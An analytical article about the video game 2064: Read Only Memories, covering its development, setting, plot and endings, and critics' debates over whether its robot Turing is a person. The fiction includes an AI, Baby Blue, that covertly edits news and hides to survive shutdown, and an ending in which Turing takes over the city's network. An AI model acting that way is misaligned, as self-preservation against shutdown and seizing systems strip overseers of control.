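# 2064: Read Only Memories and its sapient robot, Turing

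## What is 2064: Read Only Memories, and who made it?

*2064: Read Only Memories* is a cyberpunk adventure game by MidBoss, a small studio in San Francisco. Cyberpunk is science fiction set in unequal, corporate-run cities with advanced technology. MidBoss released the game for personal computers on October 6, 2015, as *Read Only Memories*, and reissued it with voice acting and its present name on January 17, 2017. The player plays a poor journalist in a future San Francisco. One night a small robot named Turing, the first machine with thoughts and feelings of its own, breaks into the journalist's apartment and asks for help finding their missing creator. The search uncovers a company's plan to control the network everyone depends on, and it ends with a decision about whether all other robots should get a mind like Turing's.

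### How the game is played

The screen shows each room, bar or street in coarse pixels, roughly as the journalist would see it. The player clicks on things to examine them, take them or use something on them. Many adventure games of the 1980s and 1990s made players hunt for the few pixels that responded to a click and try every object on every other. John James, the game's director, wrote in PlayStation Blog's *Blending Future and Past* that MidBoss mostly removed this because it added little except "artificial difficulty" and frustration. According to The Escapist's *Read Only Memories Review*, the journalist never carries more than a few items and can't use any of them on most things in a scene. Where an item is needed, a prompt offers a short list of choices.

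The puzzles that remain are light. In GameSpot's two examples, the player throws a brick to scatter protesters blocking the way into a gene-splicing clinic, and orders an appletini for someone in a bar who has information and wants a fruity drink. There are also occasional small games of skill, such as switching traffic lights to stop a car from getting away. James says that most puzzles have more than one solution and that the choice can change how the story runs, often without the player noticing. The middle chapters also contain many errands, and the reviewer at emshort.blog (2016), a blog about interactive fiction, wrote that they made the story start to feel like "a string of missions".

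Most of the time, though, the player reads and picks replies. There are usually three, which TV Tropes describes as sympathetic, neutral and sardonic. Kindness is normally the safe choice, but some characters take it for insincerity. A conversation can fail if the other character gets angry or loses patience, and the journalist then misses whatever that character might have said. The Escapist's reviewer took nine hours to finish the six chapters and spent most of that time reading. Kotaku Australia classed the game as closer to a visual novel, a form in which the player mainly reads an illustrated story and makes occasional choices.

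The journalist has no face or voice. Players choose a name, a set of pronouns (including ones they make up) and even a diet, which James admits the team had no plan for. Turing does much of the talking, looking things up on the network and explaining the city as they go. How the player treats Turing affects the ending.

### Neo-San Francisco in 2064

The story takes place in the days before Christmas 2064. Personal assistant robots called ROMs, short for Relationship and Organizational Managers, have replaced phones and computers. People regard them as harmless tools. Mechanics of Magic's *Who Gets to Count as Human in 2064* (2026) contrasts this view with Turing's anxieties, jokes and independent decisions. The technology company Parallax makes the ROMs, which all connect to a single network, the meshnet. Parallax also runs an integrated web service that Push Square's *2064* calls "colossal".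 Corporations have taken over much of the work of government. The police are private, and Lexi Rivers, the detective who helps the journalist, resents how easily a rich client can make a crime disappear.

Medicine has changed people's bodies as well. Many citizens have cybernetic implants, some of which feed virtual reality straight into the wearer's head. Others are hybrids, humans whose bodies have been altered with animal genes. While the game was in development, James told Diehard GameFAN that gene therapy gives a person sharper sight or hearing, or more agility, with side effects such as elongated ears or differently shaped pupils. Some hybrids wanted the change, while others needed the treatment to survive an illness.

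A protest movement called the Human Revolution campaigns against hybrids and thinking machines. It wants the law to class hybrids as non-human, which would strip them of their rights. CGMagazine points out that this would include people whose gene treatment saved their lives. The movement's objections are not quite consistent, since according to TV Tropes it accepts cybernetic limbs and implants, although some cynics in the city expect it to target people who have them after it has dealt with the hybrids. Matt Conn, who created the game, said before its release in KQED's *Imagining Life in Neo-San Francisco for 'Read Only Memories'* that he did not want to show the group as purely evil, and its members give reasons for their views if the player talks to them.

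The city's past holds one precedent for dangerous machines. Armies once used androids with human brains, which were so murderous that the Geneva Convention now bans them. Nobody associates those androids with the little robots that keep people's diaries.

### The story up to Big Blue

The journalist earns little from reviewing gadgets and games and lives in a run-down studio apartment. Turing breaks in during the early hours of December 21. Unknown attackers have kidnapped Turing's creator, Hayden Webber, an old friend of the journalist who engineers machine intelligence at Parallax. Source Gaming's *Character Chronicle* (2023) recounts that Turing ran simulations to decide whom to ask for help, and the journalist had the best odds of solving the case.

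They start with Hayden's apartment, where someone has sprayed the Human Revolution's slogans on the building, making the movement the obvious suspect. During the search an assailant attacks them both, and the journalist wakes up in a hospital room next to Dr. Yannick Fairlight, the embittered former chief executive of Parallax. Fairlight points them toward the Human Revolution. (The game reveals much later that he arranged both the attack and the meeting.) The lead goes nowhere, and the slogans turn out to be the work of two teenagers with no serious tie to the movement, one of whom mostly wants his father's attention.

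By now the pair have found some allies. Lexi gives the journalist a laser gun for self-defense. Jess Meas, a short-tempered attorney and cat hybrid, defends other hybrids in court. TOMCAT, a hacker who knew Hayden, breaks into Parallax's network and finds encrypted security camera footage of Hayden's murder, moments after the kidnapping. TOMCAT decides that Turing should not watch it, and the player doesn't see it either. The search for Hayden therefore ends fairly early in the game, and the journalist and Turing then try to find out who wanted him dead and why. The player never learns for certain who killed him.

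From this point there are two lines of inquiry, one of which concerns the press. Somebody is changing news articles to favor Parallax and disparage the Human Revolution, but the copies on the publishers' servers remain unchanged. People who might explain this are dying. One man has been dead in his chair since before the story opened, another drowns when his self-driving car goes into the bay, and a truck runs down a third person in front of Turing and the journalist. Turing, already grieving for Hayden, comes to suspect that the killings are somehow their own fault.

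The articles are the work of Baby Blue, an AI program that Parallax built to collect users' personal data through their ROMs and tailor search results to each user. The company meant to shut it down, but Baby Blue survived by hiding on the meshnet. It has been editing the news to protect itself and Parallax.

The second line of inquiry leads to Vincent Mensah, a Parallax engineer who is trying to leave the country. Mensah knows about Hayden's work, including an earlier robot that Hayden built and switched off. He also knows that Baby Blue has a larger successor, Big Blue. Parallax will start Big Blue on Christmas Day and gain control of the meshnet. Nearly everyone in the city gets their information through a ROM, and every ROM relies on the meshnet, so Parallax could then decide what people find when they look something up. Turing, TOMCAT and the journalist have a few days to act.

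### How MidBoss came to make it

MidBoss grew out of GaymerX, a convention for LGBTQ gamers that Conn founded. It was first held in San Francisco in August 2013. James recalls that the organizers had just finished running it, and had the words "make your own games" fresh in mind, when they formed a studio and asked him to be director and lead artist. Valerie Amelia Thompson and Philip Jones wrote the script, and Matthew Hopkins, who records as 2 Mello, composed the music.

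MidBoss raised money for the game on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The campaign opened in November 2013 with a goal of $62,064, passed it on December 11 and closed with $64,378, according to Engadget's *Queer-friendly cyberpunk adventure game Read Only Memories reaches funding goal* (2013). Ouya, the maker of a small game console, had promised to match the original goal in return for temporary console exclusivity, which brought the total to about $126,000. Conn said MidBoss had timed the campaign to qualify for Ouya's money.

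The game pitched to backers began differently. During the campaign, The Escapist described a journalist who receives a test version of the newest ROM along with a mysterious note from a friend. In the finished game, Turing works out on their own whom to approach, then picks the lock. The change to the plot is small, but it matters a good deal in a story about whether a robot is a product or a person.

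The main model was *Snatcher*, a 1988 cyberpunk adventure by the Japanese designer Hideo Kojima. In *The timely retrofuturism of point-and-click adventure Read Only Memories* (Dimopoulos, 2015), Conn says he loved *Snatcher* so much as a teenager that he made his own sequel. Imitating it was also practical, because the form relied on pictures, music and text, and MidBoss began with a story, an artist and a musician. Its lead programmer did not really join until the end of the Kickstarter campaign. Another influence was *Gabriel Knight*, an adventure series whose first game treats New Orleans almost as a character. Conn wanted to do the same for San Francisco. For example, if the player examines the carousel building in Golden Gate Park, Turing recites some of its history.

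Development had no fixed schedule. Conn describes the team adding systems, scrapping areas and restarting them until they had to release the game or "starve to death". For every scene, the team asked what a player who did the bare minimum would need to take away from it.

### Conn's two aims

In November 2013, while the campaign was still running, Conn told the trade site Gamasutra what he wanted from the game (Ligman 2013, *Q&A*). His first aim was to picture San Francisco fifty years on, when today's prejudices have faded. Gay and transgender characters could then appear on equal terms with everyone else, without being defined by their identity. He imagined the city's people fighting about other things, such as overcrowding and synthetic implants, and players could draw parallels with present-day struggles if they wished.

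Conn's second aim was to warn about the loss of privacy. He had co-founded a technology company before GaymerX, and came away thinking that Silicon Valley could be "evil" in its pursuit of personal data. He used ROMs to extend that trend to a time "when there is literally no privacy". Like smartphones, ROMs look after their owners and anticipate their needs. Conn thought this was very convenient but also "super creepy", because the robots and the company behind them know so much about people.

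Both aims survive in the finished game. The first explains why hostility in Neo-San Francisco falls on hybrids and machines instead of on gay or transgender people. Conn said in 2015 that he hoped players who were not queer would understand queer lives better by watching "a new class of outsiders". The second led to Baby Blue and Big Blue. The two aims conflict somewhat in the ROM, which is both the gadget a company uses to spy on its customers and the body of the character whose rights the player is supposed to care about. A player who heeded only the warning would have good reason not to let a friendly, talkative robot into their home.

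### Versions and later history

The first addition was a free epilogue called "Endless Christmas", in which players who have reached the best ending can wander the city and talk to their friends. TechRaptor reported an announced release date of January 22, 2016, and Nelson (2016) wrote that same month that it was live. Source Gaming mistakenly dates the epilogue to the 2017 edition, probably because that edition extended it with new places to visit.

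That edition brought the game to the PlayStation 4 with 29 voice actors, rewritten dialogue and new puzzles (Gematsu, 2016), and owners of the computer version got all of it free. Melissa Hutchison, best known as Clementine in Telltale's *The Walking Dead* games, plays Turing. James told Con Freaks and Geeks that many people who auditioned went straight for a "robot voice", which became tiresome within minutes. This was a problem because Turing talks more than anyone else in the game. Versions for the PlayStation Vita, Xbox One, phones and the Nintendo Switch followed between December 2017 and August 2018.

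Conn stepped down in late March 2018 after former employees alleged sexual harassment, low pay and a toxic workplace, according to GamesBeat's *GaymerX and MidBoss sever ties and name new leadership*. He had responded to the accusations by saying he had "made some major mistakes", GamesIndustry.biz's *MidBoss CEO accused of exploitative practices, sexual harassment* reported. MidBoss continued under a new chief executive, Cade Peterson, and released a sequel, *Read Only Memories: Neurodiver*, in May 2024.

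## What makes Turing a person in the game?

Cliqist's *2064 Read Only Memories Does It Pass the Turing Test* (2018) notes that Turing is named after the British mathematician Alan Turing and the test he proposed for machine intelligence. In that test, a person exchanges written messages with a hidden partner, and a machine passes if the person can't tell it from a human. Nobody in Neo-San Francisco gives Turing a test like this. The player learns almost at once that Turing is sapient, which The A.V. Club's *Read Only Memories* explains as able to think independently, feel and develop a personality. Since this mostly settles whether Turing can think, the story's open question is whether people will treat Turing as a person, meaning someone whose choices and interests count in their own right and whom nobody can own.

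The case that Turing is a person rests mostly on how they behave. Some of that behavior is weak evidence, because a very good personal assistant would also be cheerful, helpful and fond of its owner. The scenes in which Turing is mistaken, unhappy or inconvenient are stronger evidence.

### Simulations, paintings and grief

At first Turing seems like a tactless gadget. They chose the journalist by running simulations. According to Source Gaming, they complain about human sleep cycles, criticize the journalist's hygiene and ask whether the journalist would consider cybernetic implants, all before introducing themself properly. They also break the journalist's laptop while trying to remove malware from it. TV Tropes attributes the rudeness to inexperience, and it fades as Turing meets more people. Turing later tells the journalist that the choice was purely statistical, but that numbers are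 never the whole story.

Turing thinks faster than a human but reasons no better, and without the meshnet they remember about as much as an ordinary person. They know everything about the history of sport and believe that professional wrestling is real. The plot explains these limits. Hayden wrote a fairly lightweight program that simulates a mind, not a brain, and ran it on good but unexceptional hardware. People in 2064 had assumed that a thinking machine would need hardware far beyond anything available.

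Turing can also die. Turing at first assumes that someone could rebuild their body after fatal damage and they would carry on as before. Melody Flores, a retired technology magnate who becomes a kind of aunt to Turing, explains that their personality and hardware are too closely intertwined for one to survive without the other. This matters to the case for personhood because it would be much easier to think of Turing as replaceable equipment if they could come back from a backup.

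Early in Turing's life, Hayden showed them a century of archived public television, including *The Joy of Painting*, in which the American painter Bob Ross taught viewers to paint landscapes. Turing took up painting, and according to The A.V. Club they make abstract pictures to express their feelings. In one conversation, Turing can't see why anyone would value an object because a celebrity signed it. The journalist can then claim to have bought them an official Bob Ross painting set for their birthday. Turing is thrilled, then disappointed to learn that it was a joke, and concedes the point after noticing how much they wanted the set.

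Turing can also reject part of their own design. In an optional conversation described by TV Tropes, they discover that every ROM's core programming compels it to love and advertise Hassy, a soft drink, whenever it sees or hears the name. Other ROMs aren't capable of minding this, but it frightens Turing so much that they physically remove the compulsion. Their code changes all the time as they learn, but here they decide which of their motives to keep.

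Turing grieves for much of the middle of the game after learning that Hayden is dead. They try to stay determined but keep turning angry or sullen. If the journalist asks for too much background information, Turing snaps, and the journalist can respond by telling them how helpful they have been. At one point Turing wonders where they are in the Kübler-Ross model, which divides grief into denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. They can recite everything ever posted about grief but still can't avoid it. They also make the recognizably human mistake of blaming themself, first for failing to stop the kidnapping and then for the murders that follow.

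Turing also shows smaller signs of a conscience. They feel guilty about lying to the police, breaking into an apartment and stealing a car, even though they think the investigation requires it. They hold grudges, too. At the end of the second chapter, Turing sums up the case, including how they and the journalist are getting along. A player who has been harsh with Turing can still change course at that point. By the last chapter, Turing no longer waits for the journalist's approval and takes on an attacker at their own risk.

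A skeptic could reply that a machine might produce all of this without feeling anything. That is true of Turing outside the story, where the lines come from a script, but the writers decided that within the story Turing does have feelings. The scenes can show what would be at stake in treating such a being as a tool.

### The First Law of Robotics

Early in the game, Turing and the journalist discuss science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which says that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. Roger Clarke recounts that Asimov formulated his laws with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940 and built them into the architecture of his fictional robots' brains. Turing offers no such guarantee and instead asks, "why don't you walk around murdering people?"

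The argument behind this question is that restraint doesn't require a built-in ban. Most people never kill anyone, although nothing in their brains makes it impossible. They care about others, would feel guilty, want to go on living among people who trust them, and know that the police would come. The A.V. Club's reviewer connects the reply with the social contract, the idea that people accept limits in return for the benefits of living together. If that explains human restraint, it could also explain a robot's, provided the robot has similar attachments and something to lose.

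Turing meets this condition fairly well. They are attached to the journalist, TOMCAT and Melody, they feel guilt, and they can be hurt and killed. Like the Hassy compulsion, a built-in First Law would be a motive that someone else installed without asking. It also wouldn't always give clear guidance. Near the end of the game, Turing kills Dekker, an android with a human brain who is hunting the journalist. If Dekker counts as a human being, the First Law would forbid Turing both to harm him and to stand by while he harmed the journalist.

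The comparison is weaker as a reason to trust Turing. People can predict each other reasonably well because they share a biology and a long childhood, and because billions of them have lived together. Turing is very young and the only one of their kind. Even among humans, affection and conscience sometimes fail, which is why societies also have courts and prisons. Turing's question is a fair rebuke to someone who assumes that only robots need a reason not to kill, but it depends on Turing resembling humans in the relevant way, which is what a nervous questioner would want to find out.

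The bargain also seems lopsided. A social contract is supposed to protect those who keep to it. Turing keeps to it in a city where people buy and own ROMs, and where probably no one would call it murder if an owner switched one off.

### "Property"

Very early in the game, Turing has to register the journalist as their owner. Serena Nelson writes in Cliqist that the player chooses a name, diet and pronouns at this point. The process is a lot like setting up a new phone, so there is little reason to dwell on the word "owner".

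Later, while talking to another human, the journalist refers to Turing as an object they own. The player cannot avoid this. Katherine Cross, reviewing the game for Boing Boing, recounts that Turing afterwards reprimands the journalist, who has apparently forgotten that Turing is sapient and never consented to being owned. Nothing the player says in reply makes any difference.

Cross thinks the lack of choice is the point. In her view Turing is the real protagonist, and the player only creates the conditions in which Turing can grow. Taking away the player's control for a moment is a reminder of whose story it is. (An editor's note under the review discloses that MidBoss supported Cross's writing through the crowdfunding site Patreon.)

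This is a persuasive account of who the main character is, but a player who has treated Turing well for hours gets scolded for words the writers chose, and could reasonably feel that the scolding is meant for somebody else. The registration partly justifies the scene. Even the kindest player became Turing's owner at the start, probably without a second thought, and the forced remark only states that arrangement openly.

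The registration also complicates Turing's complaint, because Turing carried it out. Turing may have gone through a standard ROM procedure without consenting to it, just as Turing had the Hassy compulsion without liking Hassy. Or Turing may not have thought about ownership yet and has since learned to object to it. People often put up with an arrangement for some time before they work out what is wrong with it.

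Carly Smith makes a different criticism in Women Write About Comics' *Read Only Memories’ Cute Robots of the Future and Respect for Identities*. She writes that the player's privilege puts Turing in the uncomfortable position of having to call the player out, and that she wishes Turing "had been madder". That seems right, because if Turing is a person, the journalist has just described a friend as a possession, and a reprimand is a mild response that lets the player off lightly. The writers could clearly make Turing furious, as they do after Hayden's death, and Smith herself describes Turing as frustrated, confused and even angry on learning some painful truths about Hayden's work.

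### Grace

Turing was Hayden's second attempt at a sapient machine. The first was Grace, whom the game presents as Turing's sister. She decided that she was female and insisted on a pink casing. She was also extremely likeable, which, according to TV Tropes, led Hayden to suspect that everything about her, from her mannerisms to her gender, was a ploy to make humans care about her. He and Fairlight doubted that she could really think for herself. Hayden classed her as a failure and shut her down, apparently without remorse.

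Turing learns about this while looking into Hayden's past. After studying Grace's personality profile, they conclude that Hayden was wrong and that Grace was simply nice by nature. Until then Turing had idealized their maker and spent days trying to rescue him. Now they have to accept that he may have destroyed someone much like them because he found her too pleasant to be believable. They also have to accept that they might not exist if Hayden had been satisfied with Grace, since he would have had less reason to try again.

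Turing's verdict doesn't quite settle what Grace was. Turing could examine her code, which is better evidence than humans ever have about each other's sincerity, but they were not neutral about a sister. More importantly, sincerity doesn't prove sapience, since a simple machine could be friendly without pretending or thinking.

Hayden's reasoning was even worse. He wanted a machine with a humanlike mind, but when people responded to one, he took their response as a sign that it was fake. By that standard any machine would fail, either for lacking feelings or for imitating them. Grace turns out to have nothing to do with the murders or with Big Blue. She is in the story mainly to show how easily the person judging whether a machine is real can get it wrong, and how little the machine can do about it.

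### How Turing comes to "they"

Turing is unsure of their own gender and starts to think about it after learning about Grace, who was certain of hers. They notice that people often call them "he" and suspect that their blue casing is part of the reason. Source Gaming's profile says its writer thought of Turing as a guy until this conversation.

Critics disagree about where Turing ends up on gender and pronouns. Source Gaming says Turing settles on "they". Smith's review says Turing has not given pronouns much thought but opts for "they" when asked. TV Tropes describes Turing as largely indifferent to what people call them, while Nelson writes in Cliqist that Turing struggles with the idea of gender and is still undecided at the end. GameSpot's reviewer calls Turing "gender-fluid" and mentions the robot's pronoun preference, but uses "he" through much of the review.

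Most of these accounts are compatible, because Turing can prefer "they" while remaining unsure whether gender applies to them at all, and not mind very much when people use another pronoun. GameSpot's "he" looks like the reviewer's own habit, and Smith also lapses into "he". Some of the remaining differences could come from the replies each player chose, or from the dialogue MidBoss rewrote for the 2017 edition.

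The question about pronouns also shows Turing's changing status. During registration, Turing asks the journalist this question as a device collecting a user's preferences. Later, somebody asks Turing the same question, treating Turing as a person rather than a device.

Making the genderless character a robot invites an objection. In a Reddit question-and-answer session after the 2017 release, reported by Cliqist, a player complained that when a game has only one "they" character, it is often a robot or an alien, whose lack of a gender is one more way of being strange. The player did not accuse MidBoss of this, and praised the studio for TOMCAT, a human hacker who is central to the plot and also goes by "they". MidBoss replied that it had non-binary people on its team and had wanted a main non-binary character who used "they" and had human faults.

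In *Pretty obvious what the writers intended*, a 2026 article in *Game Studies*, Zingarelli distinguishes three ways games portray non-binary characters. Some games leave out any reference to the character's gender, some state the character's pronouns but not their gender, and a few state both. The article doesn't discuss *Read Only Memories*, but TOMCAT seems to belong with the characters whose gender players have to infer, since Nelson says that, to her knowledge, the game never states it outright. Turing talks about gender at some length. So although TOMCAT answers the complaint that only the robot is non-binary, the game's most explicit conversation about gender is still with the robot.

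### Does Turing win by being cute?

MidBoss worked hard to make players love Turing. Conn told Dimopoulos that the team knew "the success of the game hinged on Turing being likeable". Turing is tiny, with a glowing blue head, pink ovals for cheeks and an upbeat musical theme. GameSpot's reviewer counted about a dozen emotions on Turing's face, compared with perhaps three for each of the other main characters. James told Con Freaks and Geeks that MidBoss looked for a cute, androgynous voice that players would not tire of. The player can also hug Turing in the apartment.

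Turing's lovability is a problem for the game's argument, because being lovable has nothing to do with being a person. Players might side with Turing for much the same reasons they would side with a puppy. CGMagazine's reviewer found Turing lovable and beautifully written but thought the question of whether a machine is truly alive had become rote, which suggests that affection for Turing doesn't depend on the argument.

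Conn defends Turing's charm by arguing that charm takes more than being nice and cute. He credits Turing's appeal to their naive outlook, their love of art and the more human elements of their personality, which together make them a "cute, yet flawed little buddy". The flaws help because a Turing who snaps at the journalist, grieves badly and objects to having an owner is harder to mistake for a pet. Grace's story also supports Conn's defense, since Hayden's distrust of a charming machine led him to what was probably a terrible mistake. Still, charm doesn't settle whether a machine is a person or is faking.

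GameSpot's reviewer concludes from the game that anyone who can relate to a pretend robot can relate to anybody. But it is easy to relate to a robot that a whole team designed to be relatable. A machine that people found ugly, dull or frightening would be a harder test.

Baby Blue, the program that has been editing the news, is another possible candidate for personhood. It took what TV Tropes calls "unsettling steps" to preserve itself when Parallax wanted to shut it down, and wanting to survive is part of what makes Turing sympathetic. Yet the player never confronts Baby Blue, and the plot treats it as a malfunction to investigate. There may be good reasons to think it lacks Turing's inner life, but nobody searches its code for a personality, as Turing did with Grace's.

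## Should every robot get a mind like Turing's, and who decides?

Big Blue, the successor to the news-editing program Baby Blue, will give Parallax control of the meshnet on Christmas Day. Turing, TOMCAT and the journalist could just try to shut it down, but they plan to break into the company's server farm, connect Turing to Big Blue and use it to send Turing's source code to every ROM in the world. Hayden wrote the code, and Turing's mind has since adapted it. ROMs that download it would become sapient.

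The plan is feasible because Turing's mind can run on an ordinary household robot. The other robots would apparently gain Turing's abilities without Turing's memories, so they would wake up as individuals, not copies. A successful upload also leaves Big Blue inert, according to Source Gaming. To control what people read, Parallax would then have to rely on assistants that can think for themselves and refuse.

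### The talk with TOMCAT

Chapter 5 opens with the three of them working out what to do in a long conversation. The player can support the upload, suggest doing nothing or leave the decision to Turing. The critic at Source Gaming left it to Turing, whose life and kind were at stake. Turing chose to break in, free the other ROMs and then help them find a place in society.

The deadline is much of the reason to act. If nobody does, Parallax gains power over what almost everyone can find out. Breaking in is a serious crime, but TV Tropes notes that everyone involved would rather go to jail than let the company start Big Blue.

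The rest of the case concerns the ROMs. Carly Smith recounts in Women Write About Comics that Turing's questions come down to whether the journalist would give ROMs sapience or keep them as servants. Keeping a ROM as a servant can't wrong it if it has no thoughts or wishes, though the wording makes that option hard to choose. The upload would create beings who could object to serving, and they would all have owners on Christmas morning.

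The game also gives reasons to hesitate. Smith expects a panic if machines suddenly become individuals, given the Human Revolution's hostility to hybrids. In one optional exchange with Jess, Turing and the journalist realize that sapient ROMs would face the same discrimination as her clients. The upload could also kill Turing.

The conversation ties together two decisions that could have been separate. Big Blue must be stopped by Christmas, but waking the ROMs could wait for years. A player might well want to stop Big Blue and still have doubts about waking the ROMs, and the conversation seems to leave little room for that view. A defender of the plan could answer that Parallax would rebuild Big Blue, and that Turing may never again get near a machine that reaches every ROM. Those are decent reasons to hurry, but they don't show that the ROMs would be better off awake.

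### Into the server farm

Jess, Lexi and the two teenagers who sprayed the slogans will now help only if the player was reasonably friendly to them earlier. The journalist also sneaks into Parallax's offices to recover Hayden's research by solving a brainteaser or, failing that, finding a hard drive.

Chapter 6 begins in a maze of sewers. Lexi comes along, and so does Leon Dekker, Fairlight's assistant and bodyguard. The player can tell Dekker they don't trust him, but can't refuse his help.

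Inside, security ROMs block the way to Big Blue. The laser gun that Lexi gave the journalist would damage them beyond repair, and the allies don't mind. Turing objects because the group is about to make these same robots sapient. Dekker eventually gives in and adjusts the gun so it doesn't destroy them.

Turing's reason is unusual because the security ROMs don't have minds yet, and whether they ever will depends on the mission succeeding. If the prospect of a mind were enough to protect a machine, it would be wrong to scrap any ROM that could run Hayden's code. Turing doesn't need to claim that much, because sparing the robots is very little burden on the group.

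Dekker then incapacitates Lexi and turns out to be a combat android. He killed the people who could have explained the altered articles, and he now wants to preserve Big Blue's power and get Fairlight back onto the Parallax board. The player can't beat him in a fight and has to close doors to steer him away, although he can break them down if he gets frustrated. Turing ends the chase by luring him into an explosion, risking their own safety without consulting the journalist first.

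### Is Dekker a person?

In a single chapter, Turing protects robots that have no minds and kills Dekker, a human brain in a machine's body. In the 2017 edition, the player learns that Dekker's wife was pregnant when an accident left him a brain on life support. Flower Cybernetics, the company that Melody's mother founded, gave him an android body, but its sensors send him only data, so his mother's pie reaches him as a chemical formula. This drove him insane, and only killing still makes him feel anything. He wants to die, but his body's programming won't let him kill himself. His wife told their daughter that he was dead. At the end he asks about his daughter and thanks Turing for killing him.

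The writers clearly give Dekker the inner life of a person, and his death doesn't contradict that. He is trying to murder the journalist, and most people think it is permissible to kill a human attacker to save the victim. His wish to die adds little to the justification for killing him, because a faulty body has driven him mad and he might have wanted something else with a better one.

They are less generous with him in other ways. Although they wrote him as a person, the player mostly meets him as an obstacle. He makes hammy speeches about how evil he is and admits they are clichés, and he is the closest the game has to a conventional boss. The player learns what happened to him only when he is about to die, and the chase apparently can't end with anyone helping him.

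Dekker, like Turing, has had to live with a compulsion in his programming. Turing could remove the one about Hassy, but Dekker can't remove the one that forces him to stay alive. His case ought to worry anyone planning the upload, because Flower Cybernetics also put a mind into a machine without knowing what it would experience there. The ROMs' prospects are better, since Turing lives in a similar body and mostly enjoys it.

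### Keeping Turing's mind together

Turing, already injured, connects to Parallax's mainframe and has something like a seizure. Their face goes dull, the picture behind it blurs, and they talk gibberish until the error messages overflow the text box. The journalist, who has relied on Turing for most of the game, now has to help them stay focused, which the player does by choosing the right replies from a list.

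Smith describes this conversation as the final boss, as does Katherine Cross in her Boing Boing review. Source Gaming's critic calls it a referendum on the player and a logical way to end a game that consists largely of choosing what to say.

If the player chooses badly, the game reaches the "Flatline" ending, in which Turing dies before completing the upload and the screen imitates a computer crash. TOMCAT feels responsible, cuts off contact and falls into depression.

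### The endings

Apart from Flatline, two things decide the outcome: how Turing feels about the journalist, and whether the journalist recovered all of Hayden's source code.

| | The journalist has all of Hayden's code | Some of the code is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Turing likes the journalist | "All Good Things": every ROM becomes sapient, and Turing survives | "Sacrifice": every ROM becomes sapient, and Turing dies |
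| Turing resents the journalist | "A New Blue": Turing moves into Big Blue and takes over the meshnet | "Complicity": Turing backs out, Big Blue starts and the ROMs stay as they are |

Without the code, TOMCAT has to take apart Turing's personality to finish the program. That will probably kill Turing, whose hardware Dekker has already damaged. A Turing who likes the journalist accepts the risk for the sake of the other ROMs, but a resentful one doesn't.

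Accounts of Flatline differ slightly. Source Gaming's critic writes that Turing's death in the seizure is in vain if some of the research is missing, which suggests that complete research might still save the upload. According to TV Tropes, the upload fails whether or not the research is complete.

A New Blue is also hard to reconcile with Melody's earlier claim that Turing's personality could not survive without their hardware. Turing leaves their body lifeless and carries on inside Big Blue, so either Melody was wrong or the mind on the meshnet is a successor that remembers being Turing.

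The 2017 edition added a joke ending, in which the journalist pours spoiled milk on Big Blue and Turing yells at them for ruining the plan. This may be the closest a player can come to wrecking Big Blue without trying to wake the ROMs. TV Tropes mentions a "Clark Kent" ending, presumably named after Superman's job as a reporter, in which the journalist seems to write up the Parallax scandal. It may follow from rejecting TOMCAT's plan. In most other endings, the journalist feels too involved to report on Parallax and ghostwrites Turing's autobiography instead. Fairlight's crimes never come to light, and he is usually on course to regain the company.

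Two imaginary players show how the conditions work. The first takes Turing's early rudeness in good humor and buys Jess a drink when she asks for one. In the summary at the end of chapter 2, Turing confirms that they are getting along. When a grieving Turing snaps at them, the player says how helpful Turing's research has been. They let Turing decide about the upload, recover all of Hayden's code and keep Turing focused through the seizure. Turing survives, and the ROMs download the patch in the morning.

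The second player treats Turing as a tool. They ask Jess, a cat hybrid, whether she is TOMCAT, then tease her about her body when she gets angry. They ignore the chance to change course in the chapter 2 summary. Jess refuses to help with the mission, but this player is good at puzzles and also gets all the code. At the last moment Turing gleefully points out how horrible they have been, explains that they taught Turing to "always look out for number one", and moves into Big Blue, using the code that would have kept a friend alive to take control of the network. If the player had missed some of the code, Turing would have refused to go on and moved in with TOMCAT.

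Few people seem to play the second way. In October 2015 Conn told Dimopoulos that players had reached thousands of endings in the first two weeks, but that only "a very, very small sliver" had reached certain endings on their first run. He gave no figures and withheld the names of those endings to avoid spoilers, so it is only a guess that he meant the ones in which Turing turns on the journalist.

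Achievement figures in the games database RAWG provide some indirect evidence. About 6.5 percent of players made Jess resentful enough to refuse to help, 6.8 percent made TOMCAT resent them, and 6.0 percent made Lexi resent them. Many of these players were probably just collecting achievements, since 4.3 percent unlocked the full set, which requires upsetting all three characters. If the figures describe the same group of players, only about 2 percent upset each character without completing the set.

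### Does Turing decide anything?

Cross's view that the player only creates the conditions for Turing's growth fits the endings well, since the journalist's replies shape Turing's character and Turing then acts on it. The essay in Mechanics of Magic suggests that Turing should initiate more decisions without the player's permission, so that the gameplay would support Turing's personhood along with the dialogue.

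Turing already does this at some important moments. They choose the journalist, insist on sparing the security ROMs and kill Dekker on their own initiative. In two endings, A New Blue and Complicity, they override the player completely. The journalist's conduct and a missing file determine those endings, but the refusals can still be Turing's own decisions, because Turing has reasons for both and human decisions also depend on how other people have behaved.

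A better objection is that, on the biggest question in the story, Turing defies the journalist only after the journalist has mistreated them. There is no ending in which Turing likes the journalist but still concludes that waking every ROM would be a mistake. Even the option to let Turing decide is a favor from the journalist. Turing does act for themself, and makes the final decision on whether to risk their own life, but their independence would be more convincing if they could also disagree with a friend about the upload.

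### Nobody asks the ROMs

No ROM has a say in the upload either. This is partly unavoidable, because a ROM can't have an opinion before it has a mind, just as nobody consents to being born. But a ROM would wake up already at work, with an owner and, unless the patch removes it, the same compulsion that frightened Turing. Turing is the obvious person to speak for the others, but has shared the public's view that they are just machines, and feels guilty about it in the best ending.

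Humans don't get a vote on whether every robot gets a mind like Turing's. Turing's friends are horrified that a few people at Parallax could use Big Blue to interfere with everyone's information without asking, but then they use it to change everyone's ROM, also without asking. Their case is different because Parallax wants to keep its power and they intend to give theirs up. They are also short of time and can't expect much from a private police force that rich clients can influence. Still, ROMs assist shopkeepers and the police, and at least one makes it snow, and on Christmas morning any of them might decide to do something else.

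The importance of the journalist's manners is harder to defend. In Complicity, ROMs don't get minds because the journalist was cruel to Turing, but whether they ought to have minds doesn't depend on how one person spoke to Turing. The journalist's influence is more convincing as psychology, since Turing is very young and a few days with a bully could plausibly make them cynical.

That should worry the people planning the upload, though, because the other ROMs would presumably be just as impressionable as Turing and would wake up among owners who have always treated them as gadgets. Even a mistreated Turing keeps some faith in humanity because TOMCAT and others were kinder, but a ROM with a cruel owner might not know anybody else.

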